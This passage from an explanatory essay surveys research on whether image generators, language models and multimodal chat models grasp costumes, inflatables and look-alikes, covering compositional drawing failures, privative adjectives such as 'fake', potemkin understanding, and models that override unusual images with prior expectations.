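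By analogy, a tapir costume may be difficult to draw because captions nearly always mention tapirs as animals rather than as costumes. Lovering and Pavlick didn't test this kind of phrase. Their counts are also rough, because the program wrongly found a relation in 36 of the 100 captions they checked. The results are correlations, so something other than frequency might make common relations easier to draw.

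Image generators can leave out even common subjects. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared 10,000 captioned pictures with those that four older generators made from the same captions. They used another network to break the pictures down into 32,000 visual features. Bird feeders and DVD discs were among the things that appeared far less often in the generated pictures than in the originals, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds appeared more often. A generator could therefore draw inflatable suits badly even if it was trained on many photographs of them.

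Newer generators handle relations better. In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) repeated the physical-relations test on DALL-E 3, and the average match rose from 16.9 to 45 per cent. The comparison is approximate because some of the objects were different. DALL-E 3 did better on prompts whose phrases were more common in Google's collection of books, with a correlation of 0.43. This again suggests some dependence on familiar combinations, although the books are only a rough guide to its training data.

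ChatGPT normally rewrites a prompt before DALL-E 3 draws it, so the researchers had to tell it to leave their wording alone. For prompts such as "something that is not a snail", rewriting raised the average match from 12.3 to 40.7 per cent. It might help with costumes too, by turning "tapir costume" into a description of a plush hood with a short trunk, but the language model would then have supplied part of the knowledge needed for the picture.

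### Why success can arrive suddenly

These experiments used generators already trained on enormous datasets, so the researchers could not control which combinations the models had seen. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) instead trained small diffusion models on pictures showing only some of the eight possible combinations of shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). They used short codes instead of written prompts, which ruled out misunderstandings of the wording.

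Okawa and colleagues scored each picture with three simple classifiers, one each for shape, colour and size, and multiplied the results:

score = P(right shape) × P(right colour) × P(right size)

Multiplying the probabilities is a choice of scoring rule, not a finding, but it is sensible if a single mistake spoils the picture. When each of the three probabilities rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.51 to 0.86, so steady progress on the parts can look like a sudden breakthrough.

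The small models did improve in this way, learning to draw first the combinations in the training set, then those that differed from a training example in one feature, and then those that differed in two. After about four passes through the training data, they drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but nearly everything was red, the more common colour. After about 40 passes, a model suddenly began to draw small blue triangles, which it had never seen. It hadn't been able to draw them earlier because it couldn't yet change the colour.

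Okawa and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model. If a network has a chance *p* of learning a given skill at each step and never forgets it, the chance that it has learned all *n* skills it needs after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

If the chance *p* of learning a particular skill at each step is 0.1, the chance of having learned it is 65 per cent after 10 steps and 88 per cent after 20. The chance of having learned all of three such skills rises from 28 per cent after 10 steps to 68 per cent after 20. Drawing a cat in a tapir costume also requires several skills at once, including drawing a cat, turning a tapir's features into cloth, and putting the cloth on the cat.

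The models in this experiment eventually drew combinations missing from their training data, which counts against the idea that neural networks can only store combinations one by one. But they sometimes failed. When one feature appeared in the training pictures only on small triangles, a model kept drawing small triangles even when the code specified circles. Further training on missing combinations did not fix this, and some of it overwrote what the model had learned before. If tapirs appear in a training set only as live animals, a generator might similarly fail to separate the animal's appearance from its body.

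### Abilities that a prompt does not bring out

An image generator that draws the wrong picture may still be able to draw the right one. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles. They tried the normal request and two stronger methods at many points during training. One method exaggerated the colour in the request, and the other directly changed the network's internal numbers by adding or subtracting the part that represented a feature such as "blue".

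With the normal request, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. With either of the stronger methods, all five succeeded after about 6,000 steps, and no method worked before then. Park and colleagues conclude that the networks first learned to vary colour and size separately, and only later to connect this ability to the request.

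They found something similar with a hat, which is closer to a costume than a blue circle. They trained a model on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested it on women in hats, a combination left out of the training set. Even after 2 million training steps, the normal request tended to produce women without hats, but changing the model's internal numbers produced women with hats. DALL-E 2 might have had a similar hidden ability to draw a cat in a giraffe onesie, but we can't tell from this experiment.

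The networks also learned a feature sooner when it changed the picture more. They learned colour earlier when the red and blue contrasted strongly, and size earlier when the large and small circles differed more. In a picture, a giraffe and a plush costume with the same pattern may differ only in a few details, such as a zip and cuffs. Training would then put relatively little pressure on a generator to learn the difference between an animal and a costume of it.

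Captions often leave out properties that seem obvious, which can mislead an image generator. People rarely describe a strawberry as red, and Park and colleagues show a generator that drew a red one when asked for a "yellow strawberry". To imitate this omission, they removed "red" from some descriptions of red triangles. The more often they removed it, the longer the model took to learn to draw a blue triangle, and in the extreme case it drew only red ones. Captions also rarely say that a tapir is alive and made of flesh, so a generator may treat these properties as part of what "tapir" means.

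All these training pictures were simple or small, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that large generators have hidden abilities. The hypothesis is still a reason to try several wordings before deciding that a generator can't draw a costume.

### Depth inside a diffusion model

Chen and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion v1, a full-sized image generator trained without depth information, represents anything about a scene beyond patterns of pixels. They generated pictures in 15 steps and trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, on the network's internal numbers. One probe was meant to find the main object in the picture, and another to estimate how near or far each part was.

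They measured the first probe with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (area that the two outlines share) / (sum of their areas)

The overlap score is 1 when the probe's outline of the object matches the correct one exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. It averaged 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for an untrained copy of the network. The typical depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the untrained copy. Other AI models supplied the "correct" outlines and depths, so these figures partly reflect those models' mistakes.

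After only five steps, when the picture still looks like noise to a person, the probes on the diffusion network already scored 0.84 for the main object. A probe on the network that converts the compressed grid into a picture scored only 0.15 at that point. The diffusion network therefore encoded a layout before it was visible in the picture.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check whether the network used what the probe found, Chen and colleagues altered the internal numbers during the first few steps until the probe's outline of the object had moved. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. In 1,855 attempts, the object in the finished picture tended to move too. Its median overlap with the new outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. Changing the internal depth map also changed the depth of the finished scene. The network evidently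 used these representations to make its pictures.

This is good evidence that training on pictures and captions can produce more than surface statistics. But a person in an inflatable dinosaur suit and a tethered dinosaur balloon can have almost the same outline and depth. A network could represent outline and depth correctly and still have no information about what is inside. Researchers could use the same method to look for a distinction between wearer and clothing inside the network, and test whether changing it removes the costume from the image.

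### A bet about better generators

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that the next few generations of image generators would fix DALL-E 2's trouble with combinations. A commenter called Vitor replied that handling combinations required "an actual internal world model" and might be as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on whether a generator could do it by June 2025.

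As Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out, they agreed on five prompts:

- a stained-glass picture set in a library, where a raven with a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
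- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

A generator had ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one attempt was right in every detail. The cat and fox prompts are close to costume prompts because they put human accessories on animals. In 2022, DALL-E 2 tended to put the fox's lipstick on the astronaut instead, and one picture showed a creature that was half fox and half astronaut.

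In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers disputed his scoring, and when staff at the data-labelling company Surge judged the pictures, they passed only one prompt. Alexander withdrew the claim. Scores also differed later, when *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five and Alexander gave it three.

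| Date | Generator | Prompts passed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander) or 1 (Surge) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) or 4 (another observer) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

The writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as judge, agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, had objected from the start. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) compared the early claim to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to tension in its trainer. Someone who had made the bet also complained, in a comment on the post, that counting only the best of ten pictures made the task too easy.

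The objection to judging a generator by the best of ten pictures is strong against the early claim. If a prompt has five details and a generator gets each right 63 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 10 per cent of its pictures will be right in every detail. The chance that at least one of ten is entirely right is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so a quite unreliable generator could pass a prompt. The objection is weaker against the 2025 result, because Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five prompts right at the first try.

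After that result, Marcus argued in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that success on a few prompts that had been public for years doesn't show that a model has mastered combinations in general. He accepted that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2, and reported that it had correctly drawn a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball on top of it. His objection is fair about the five prompts, but successes on other unusual prompts make it unlikely that GPT-4o had simply learned the bet's answers.

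Alexander replies that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. On his view, models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call it real understanding when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He acknowledges that GPT-4o still failed a harder prompt, which asked for a fox with lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expects that planning and checking a picture in stages would help, but admits that he can't prove this. A simpler explanation for the failure is that each extra detail is another chance to make a mistake, as in Okawa and colleagues' formula.

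### Four-eared rabbits and newer tests

*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) provides a more varied comparison. In July 2025, the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried 17 prompts on GPT-4o that he had given ChatGPT in November 2024. The system had three chances for each prompt, and Davis explained what was wrong after each failure. ChatGPT had failed 11 of the prompts. GPT-4o failed only four of those 11, and its wrong pictures were mostly closer to the request than ChatGPT's had been.

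GPT-4o correctly drew a rabbit with four ears and a cat with human hands, so it could add the parts of one kind of creature to another without losing either. That is a better result than Shane's giraffe, although Davis didn't test costumes. When Davis asked for an aeroplane with an eagle's wings, GPT-4o drew both the eagle's wings and the ordinary ones. It also failed several prompts that depended on how things work, including one for a bicycle without wheels but with an unbroken chain, and a new one for a bicycle with both pedals placed so that someone could ride it.

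These tests are more than a year old, and newer generators may well pass them, but researchers are still working on unusual combinations. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) uses prompts such as "a hairy octopus", and pairs a rare request, such as "a horned lion", with a more common one, such as "a horned animal". For Shane's cat, the equivalent might be to pair "a cat in a tapir costume" with "a cat in an animal costume".

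*FineGRAIN* (2025) sorts the mistakes of six generators into 27 types, including colours on the wrong objects, errors of cause and effect, and trouble with requests that are possible but unlikely. *HiCoGen* (2025) includes a dog in a Superman costume, with goggles and a sign, among its examples of how to write complicated prompts. That example leaves out the hardest part of Shane's test, which is putting the appearance of one animal on another.

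### What a correct drawing shows

A generator that can reliably draw both a cat in a tapir costume and a tapir in a cat costume can produce an unusual combination and correctly show which animal is the wearer. To measure this, researchers would need to test new prompts in both directions, score every picture instead of only the best one, and report whether a language model had rewritten the prompts.

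Even perfect results would be weaker evidence that the generator distinguishes actual kind from depicted kind, because a picture shows only how things look. To draw a person in an inflatable dinosaur suit, the generator needs to produce shiny fabric, a small plastic window and perhaps a pair of shoes, all of which it can learn from photographs of such suits. It doesn't need to represent that the person would still be a person without the suit.

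A bad drawing doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept either. Many people who know what a tapir is can't draw one, and Park and colleagues' models could produce pictures that they didn't produce when prompted in the normal way.

Prompts about consequences would be more informative. A researcher could ask for the same dinosaur suit after its battery has run out, with the person still inside, or for a cat that has climbed halfway out of its tapir costume. The suit should sag over a human shape, and the half of the animal outside the costume should be a cat. Photographs of ordinary costumes would help less with these pictures, because the generator would have to show what happens when a suit deflates or a costume comes partly off.

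In such a test, ChatGPT could explain a problem correctly in text and still fail to fix it in a picture. When Davis asked for a coffee cup with many holes, ChatGPT drew one full of coffee. He pointed out that the coffee would pour out. After a second faulty picture, ChatGPT correctly explained why the cup would leak and offered to add a solid inner lining. The next picture still showed the holes and had no visible lining.

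## What language models infer from phrases such as "fake gun" and "inflatable boat"

A language model can encounter look-alikes in text alone, because many phrases describe them. An inflatable boat is still a boat but an inflatable elephant is not an elephant, so a model needs some way to combine the adjective with information about the noun.

### How an adjective changes what a noun covers

Semanticists, the linguists who study meaning, often treat a noun as the set of things it applies to. In *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995), Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee distinguish adjectives by how the set for the whole phrase relates to the set for the noun. In the table, N is the noun's set, A is the adjective's set and AN is the set for the whole phrase. The symbol ∩ means the things two sets share, ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, and ∅ is a set with nothing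 in it.

| Class | Rule | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | AN = A ∩ N | green balloon | It is green, and it is a balloon |
| Subsective | AN ⊆ N | skilful surgeon | She is a surgeon, but may not be skilful at anything else |
| Privative | AN ∩ N = ∅ | fake gun | It is not a gun |

Intersective adjectives also obey the subsective rule, but some subsective adjectives, such as "skilful", are not intersective. A skilful surgeon who plays the violin need not be a skilful violinist. Words like "alleged" fit none of the three rules, since some alleged thieves are thieves and others are not.

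"Inflatable" looks intersective in "inflatable boat", because some things are both inflatable and boats. But the intersective rule fails for "inflatable elephant". Nothing is both inflatable and an elephant, so by that rule the phrase should describe nothing, but it describes a real kind of toy.

Partee's later paper, *Privative Adjectives* (2010), offers a way out. She starts from questions such as "Is that gun real or fake?" If "gun" covered only guns, anyone who said "that gun" would already have answered the question. Her proposal is that the noun stretches to cover look-alikes as well. Write G for the set of guns and G* for the stretched set:

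G* = G ∪ (things that look like guns but are not)

The sign ∪ joins two sets. Real guns are the part of G* inside G, and fake guns are the part outside it. "Real" and "fake" now each pick out a subset of G*, so "fake" no longer needs a separate rule.

Listeners don't always broaden a noun's meaning. Kamp and Partee suggested that listeners avoid interpretations on which a description would be true of nothing, or of everything under discussion. "Stone lion" would be true of nothing if "lion" covered only animals, so listeners let it cover statues. Similarly, they let "elephant" cover a wider set, E*, which includes toy elephants. "Inflatable elephant" then describes the members of E* that are inflatable, the vinyl ones in the shop, so "inflatable" is intersective. "Boat" can keep its ordinary meaning in "inflatable boat" because some ordinary boats are inflatable.

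On this account, an inflatable N is still an N unless we have to broaden the noun's meaning to include it. Readers can tell only if they know that some real boats are inflatable and no real elephants are. Even then, the phrase may be ambiguous, because "inflatable boat" could also refer to a bath toy. "Is a fake gun a gun?" has two defensible answers, no if "gun" has its ordinary meaning (G) and yes if it has the broader one (G*), which may be one reason people disagree about such questions.

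A dinosaur costume is a costume in the ordinary sense. The last noun in an English compound usually names the kind of thing, and the noun before it describes that thing, in this case by naming what the costume depicts. A system could classify a dinosaur costume correctly by assuming that the last word names the kind, but the same shortcut would wrongly classify an inflatable dinosaur as a dinosaur. Compounds also leave the relation between their nouns unstated, so a "dog costume" may be one that makes a person look like a dog or a pumpkin outfit that fits a dog.

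### Is a fake crowd still a crowd?

In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) asked language models whether an "adjective noun" is still a "noun" for 798 pairs of words. They compared the answers with judgements they had already collected from people, about 12 for each pair. The pairs combined 102 nouns with 12 adjectives, leaving out combinations that made no sense. Six of the adjectives, including "fake", "counterfeit" and "knockoff", are typically privative, and the other six, including "homemade", "useful" and "tiny", are typically subsective. The study did not test "inflatable", so the results apply to it only by analogy.

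To find pairs that were probably new to the models, the researchers searched C4, a large public collection of web text, and identified 180 pairs that never appeared in it. They used C4 as a substitute for the models' training data, which the developers had not disclosed. A pair missing from C4 could still have appeared in the training data, or the data might have contained the same idea in other words, such as "a scarf that turned out to be counterfeit". But these 180 pairs should at least be much rarer than the most frequent quarter of the list, which the researchers used for comparison.

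People and models chose from "definitely not", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" and "definitely yes". The models were versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 2. Ross and colleagues counted the option with the highest probability as a model's answer, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-4. Each model first received five worked examples, such as whether melted ice is still ice, but none used a typically privative adjective.

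In the first experiment, a short story came before each question, such as whether a fake concert is a concert. The answer is no if the concert exists only in a band's tax returns, but yes if a political party stages it to disguise a fundraiser and a band plays. Each of the 28 adjective-noun pairs had two such stories, one pointing to each answer. The largest Llama 3 model, Qwen 2 and Mixtral chose the intended answer about as often as people did. All the models except the largest Llama 2 model did as well on new pairs as on common ones. That model often answered "unsure", which counted as wrong.

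However, only six of the 28 pairs were missing from C4, and a story alone can provide the answer. A model told that an event never happened doesn't need to work out how "fake" changes the meaning of "concert".

The second experiment removed the stories and used all 798 pairs. The best models' answers fell within one standard deviation of the average human rating for up to 95 per cent of the pairs. But a fixed rule that answered "definitely yes" for the typically subsective adjectives and "unsure" for the others did nearly as well, and only the largest Llama 3 model beat it.

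Ross and colleagues therefore also compared the whole spread of answers. For each pair, they set the share of people who chose each answer against the probability that the model gave it. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

Here *p* is the share of people who chose an answer, *q* is the model's probability for it, and *m* is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If half the people said "definitely yes" and half "definitely not", while a model put all its probability on "definitely yes", the divergence would be 0.31.

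| Source of the answers | Typically privative adjectives | Typically subsective adjectives | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2, 72 billion weights | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Mixtral | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

For adjectives like "fake", giving every answer the same probability matched the distribution of human answers better than the three best models did. People disagree so much about these phrases that a uniform distribution fits their answers fairly well. Llama 3 chose "definitely yes" too often and rarely chose "unsure". Its good overall score therefore comes largely from easy cases, such as whether a multicoloured flower is a flower.

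Ross and colleagues counted a divergence below 0.25 as reasonably human-like, and Llama 3 met that standard for 75 per cent of the pairs. It did worse where people disagreed more and where an adjective had an unusual effect. The most relevant failure for inflatables is "homemade cat". Homemade bread is bread, just as an inflatable boat is a boat, but a homemade cat is presumably a toy. People's answers on whether it is a cat were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", while nearly all the models favoured "definitely yes". Llama 3's divergence for this pair was 1.00, the maximum.

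Llama 3 did much better on "homemade cat" when it wrote 12 short stories about one before answering the question for each story. The divergence fell to 0.33. Many of the stories were about knitted or cardboard cats. In one, a boy and his mother sew a cat from old T-shirts, and Llama 3 judged that it was probably not a cat. The model could evidently tell a cloth cat from a real cat, but its immediate answer hadn't reflected this. For "fake crowd", Llama 3 accepted hired fans in costumes as a crowd in one story but not mannequins in another.

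However, the stories made the overall match worse, with only 61 per cent of pairs below 0.25. Some stories were based on a misreading of the phrase, and others were too alike. For example, all 12 about a fake concert had much the same plot.

The best evidence for composition, working out a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its parts, is that new pairs were no harder than common ones. How often a pair occurred in C4 made no significant difference to Llama 3's divergences in a statistical analysis. A model that had only stored an answer for each phrase should have done worse on the new ones. But a model could also handle new pairs without composing meanings, for example by following a crude rule such as "homemade things are real". "Homemade cat" looks like a case of this. Ross and colleagues left open whether the models composed meanings or used some other heuristic.

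None of these pairs was a compound of two nouns, like "dinosaur costume". The researchers cite earlier work in which models including GPT-3 and Llama 2 generalised poorly to new compounds of this kind.

### Copying from familiar phrases

Analogy is a more sophisticated alternative to composition. Someone who has never heard of a counterfeit scarf might reason that it is still a scarf, because scarves are accessories like purses and watches, and counterfeit purses and fake watches are still purses and watches. In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) built a program that relied on analogy to test how far this strategy goes.

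The program stored the human ratings for 279 common pairs. Given a new pair, it looked up similar nouns and, in one version, a similar adjective. It then combined these into phrases, kept up to five that it had ratings for, and used those ratings to predict the new ones. For pairs missing from C4, the program's best average divergence from human ratings was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3. The program's successes and failures also explained less than a fifth of the variation in Llama 3's, so this kind of copying doesn't account well for Llama 3's behavior.

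The program did worst on phrases like "homemade money", with a divergence of 0.81. Nearly every "homemade" phrase it had stored described a genuine member of the category, so it had almost no evidence that homemade money isn't real money.

Ross and colleagues then asked people to reason by analogy about 96 of the pairs. The 143 participants whose answers counted could think of an analogy only 56 per cent of the time. When they did, their answers were often close to those of people who had reasoned freely. For "homemade money" and "homemade currency", though, analogies led people to very different conclusions. Each pair had at most 12 answers, and none of the differences for single pairs was statistically significant. The researchers had also picked nouns for "homemade" that they expected to cause trouble.

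They conclude that analogy explains many human judgements but not all of them, and that people probably also compose meanings. They regard Llama 3's results as encouraging rather than as proof. That caution is justified because the program was a weak comparison. It had only one common phrase with "knockoff" stored and none with "unimportant", whereas Llama 3 had learned from vastly more text. A program with millions of stored phrases might match Llama 3.

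The two strategies aren't sharply distinct. One participant's analogy for "false impression" was "wrong interpretation", which is hard to think of without first working out what a false impression is.

"Inflatable" would allow a stricter test. A model could correctly judge that an inflatable giraffe isn't a giraffe by analogy with an inflatable elephant. But if its training data often included inflatable castles, which are toys, the same kind of analogy would suggest that an inflatable hospital isn't a hospital. Most people would probably say that it is one if doctors can treat patients inside it. To answer correctly, a model would need to take into account that hospitals are for treating patients.

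### The altered raccoon and the altered coffeepot

A story can describe a disguise in more detail than a two-word phrase. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), Han, Ransom and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two of the stories that Keil had used with children. One is about the raccoon altered to look and smell like a skunk. In the other, doctors seal a coffeepot, saw off its handle and spout, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food.

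GPT-4 answered that the animal was still a raccoon, because its genetic makeup had not changed, and that the coffeepot was now a bird feeder, because it had a new function. Adults usually make the same judgements about animals and artefacts. GPT-3.5 also answered that the coffeepot was now a bird feeder, but called the animal both a skunk and a raccoon.

GPT-4's responses are weak evidence that it had a general concept of disguise. Han and colleagues report one response from each model to each story, and describe results of this sort as "little more than anecdotal". The stories are also famous in psychology, and the researchers warn that GPT-4's training data probably included such questions in some form, perhaps with the usual answers and the reasons for them. GPT-4's mention of genes might have come from a summary of Keil's work.

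Another question in the same set was whether a round object three inches across is more likely to be a pizza or a quarter, the American coin. Pizzas vary in size, but all quarters are just under an inch across. GPT-4 nevertheless chose the quarter, suggesting that it might be an "oversized novelty quarter". Han and colleagues consider this a plausible way for the object to count as a quarter. In Partee's terms, though, it counts as one only if the meaning of "quarter" is broadened, since nobody could spend it.

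GPT-4 also tended to rely on overall resemblance when the question depended on something else. If poodles can bite through wire, that is better evidence that German shepherds can too than if Dobermanns can, because poodles seem less likely to manage it. People judge such arguments this way, but GPT-4 chose the argument from Dobermanns because they are more like German shepherds. It made the same kind of choice in all four examples where the property and overall resemblance supported different answers.

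That habit would cause trouble with costumes, because the useful comparison depends on the property. A balloon is a better guide than an ordinary pedestrian to how an inflatable suit will behave in the wind, but a worse guide to what a car would do to the person inside. However, the four examples were again single responses, from a model that has had several successors.

### From "all bears" to this bear

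If someone learns that bears have a certain hormone, they will expect a particular bear to have it, but how strongly depends on the wording. In a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Susan Gelman and her colleagues, adults and four-year-olds were most willing to extend a new property to a particular animal after hearing that "all bears" had it, less willing after "bears", and least willing after "some bears". A statement about "bears" in general is called a *generic*, and it allows exceptions.

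Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with small multimodal chat models that anyone can download. They first checked whether ten models could do what the task requires. One test asked whether particular things were present in photographs, with 20 questions for each of 1,222 categories. The best model answered all 20 correctly for only 66 per cent of the categories. Another tested the words "all" and "some". Many models wrongly answered "no" when every object had the colour in question. Only the versions of Qwen3-VL with about 4 and 8 billion weights were almost perfect on both words in both text and pictures.

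The researchers tested these two models with made-up properties, such as being "daxable", and 100 categories that both had identified without error. Both models followed the same order as people, giving "yes" the highest probability after "all", a lower one after the generic and the lowest after "some". They did so whether the question came with a photograph or only mentioned "my bear".

The 8-billion-weight model's internal numbers also grouped the sentences by meaning. In its middle layers, "every bear" was close to "all bears", and "certain bears" to "some bears". Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether the model uses this grouping to reach its answers.

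A single word can therefore control how broadly the two models apply a new fact within a category. Only these two of the ten models qualified for the experiment, and both are small models from the same family, so the result may not hold for other current models.

The experiment didn't test which things a model counts as bears. A model that has learned that all bears have the hormone should extend this to a bear in a photograph, but not to an inflatable bear or a person in a bear suit. The text version is also ambiguous, since "my bear" would often mean a teddy bear, which has no hormones. A minimal pair with a live bear and an inflatable one would show whether a model extends the property only to actual bears or to anything people call a bear.

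### Correct definitions and wrong applications

A language model might define "costume" correctly and still misjudge particular costumes. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this gap undermines many of the tests researchers give models.

School exams can be short because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will reveal it. Mancoridis and colleagues express this mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if someone accepts *x* as a valid definition or example of a concept and 0 if they don't, and let *f*\* be the correct version of that function. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* for which the following holds:

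if a person has *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept. But a model might make mistakes that no person would, so it could answer every question in *S* correctly even though *f* differs from *f*\*. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

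"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biased thinking. Each model defined a concept, then had to recognise examples of it, produce one, and edit one so that it did or did not fit. The models gave correct definitions 94 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the tasks of producing an example and 40 per cent of the editing tasks.

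When recognising examples, the models were wrong in about 28 per cent of cases. The reported failure rate is 0.55, but it is scaled so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, scores 1. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

A correct definition may be too little evidence that a model understands a concept, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply the idea a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues addressed this by counting only cases in which a model had also classified several examples correctly. Its later answers in those cases were only modestly better. People who know the definitions might also fail the same tasks. The researchers address this objection less well, because they give examples of mistakes that they think people wouldn't make but report no human scores.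 Some of the tasks left room for disagreement, such as judging whether a Reddit post displayed a particular bias.

The researchers also looked for contradictions that don't depend on human labels. They asked a model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. In a broader test, models wrote new questions, answered them, and then graded the answers, including some they had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grades differed from the expected grade in about 31 per cent of cases overall, and 33 per cent for o3-mini.

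Mancoridis and colleagues treat that last figure as a lower limit on misunderstanding, since a model can also fail to detect its own mistakes. Their reading assumes that every mismatch reflects a misunderstood concept. The true rate could be lower, because arithmetic errors and ambiguous questions would also produce mismatches.

The same method would work for costumes. After asking a model to define the word, researchers could ask it to identify which of several people in police jackets are wearing costumes, describe a costume that nobody would recognise without an explanation, and change one detail of a scene so that a nurse's uniform becomes a costume. A memorised definition would help little with the last task, because the uniform can stay the same.

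All the models in the study now have successors, so its failure rates are not estimates for the models of late 2026. Its results for early reasoning models are mixed evidence that newer models will do better. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest failure rate of the seven models at recognising examples and rarely contradicted itself about examples it had generated, but it failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, and no model failed more.

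## Multimodal chat models: what they see and what they expect to see

Given a photograph of the person in the dinosaur suit, a multimodal chat model can identify the figure and answer a question about what happens when the suit's battery runs out, so in principle it could take every test for costumes and inflatables described so far. But it can also answer many questions about a picture without using the picture much, because its language model has already learned what streets, giraffes and dinosaurs are usually like.

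### How a picture enters a language model

According to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, early models of this kind typically joined an image network to a language model through a small connecting network, and kept the image network's weights fixed. In the simplest version, the image network produces a list of numbers *v* for each patch of the picture, and the connecting network multiplies it by a table of weights *W*:

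*e* = *W* *v*

Training adjusts *W* until the language model can use *e* much as it uses a word's embedding. Later models use sharper images and more elaborate connections.

A detail can get lost at two points. First, the image network may barely encode it, especially if that network comes from an image-text model such as CLIP and captions rarely mention the detail. The network should often encode the difference between real things and look-alikes, since CLIP's embeddings contain a direction for it. Second, the language model may give too little weight to a detail that does reach it.

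Bayes' rule, which describes how an ideal reasoner combines an expectation with new evidence, shows how this can happen:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 descriptions of a giraffe's coat mention spots, so the odds before seeing the image are 999 to 1 in favour of spots. If the patch embeddings are 50 times as likely to come from a plain giraffe as from a spotted one, the odds are still about 20 to 1 in favour of spots. If they are 10,000 times as likely, the odds become about 10 to 1 against. A chat model doesn't literally do this calculation, but its training rewards something similar, because a model that always predicts "spots" will be right about nearly every giraffe.

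Expectations help a model interpret a blurred or dark picture, but they cause errors when the picture is clear and shows something unusual, as many pictures of costumes do.

### The giraffe without spots

In July 2023, a giraffe at Brights Zoo in Tennessee gave birth to a calf with a plain brown coat. The previous known case was probably in Tokyo in 1972, so the training data of models at the time was unlikely to include one. Janelle Shane of AI Weirdness showed photographs of the calf to two models with public demos, MMICL and InstructBLIP.

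MMICL described a giraffe standing next to a fence and never mentioned the missing spots, even after Shane told it about them. InstructBLIP once called the brown coat unusual, but didn't when she asked again. It also described chairs and a pink umbrella that weren't there. When she asked whether the giraffe was "striped, spotted, or plain", it answered that it was striped, and when she put "spotted" first, it answered that it was spotted.

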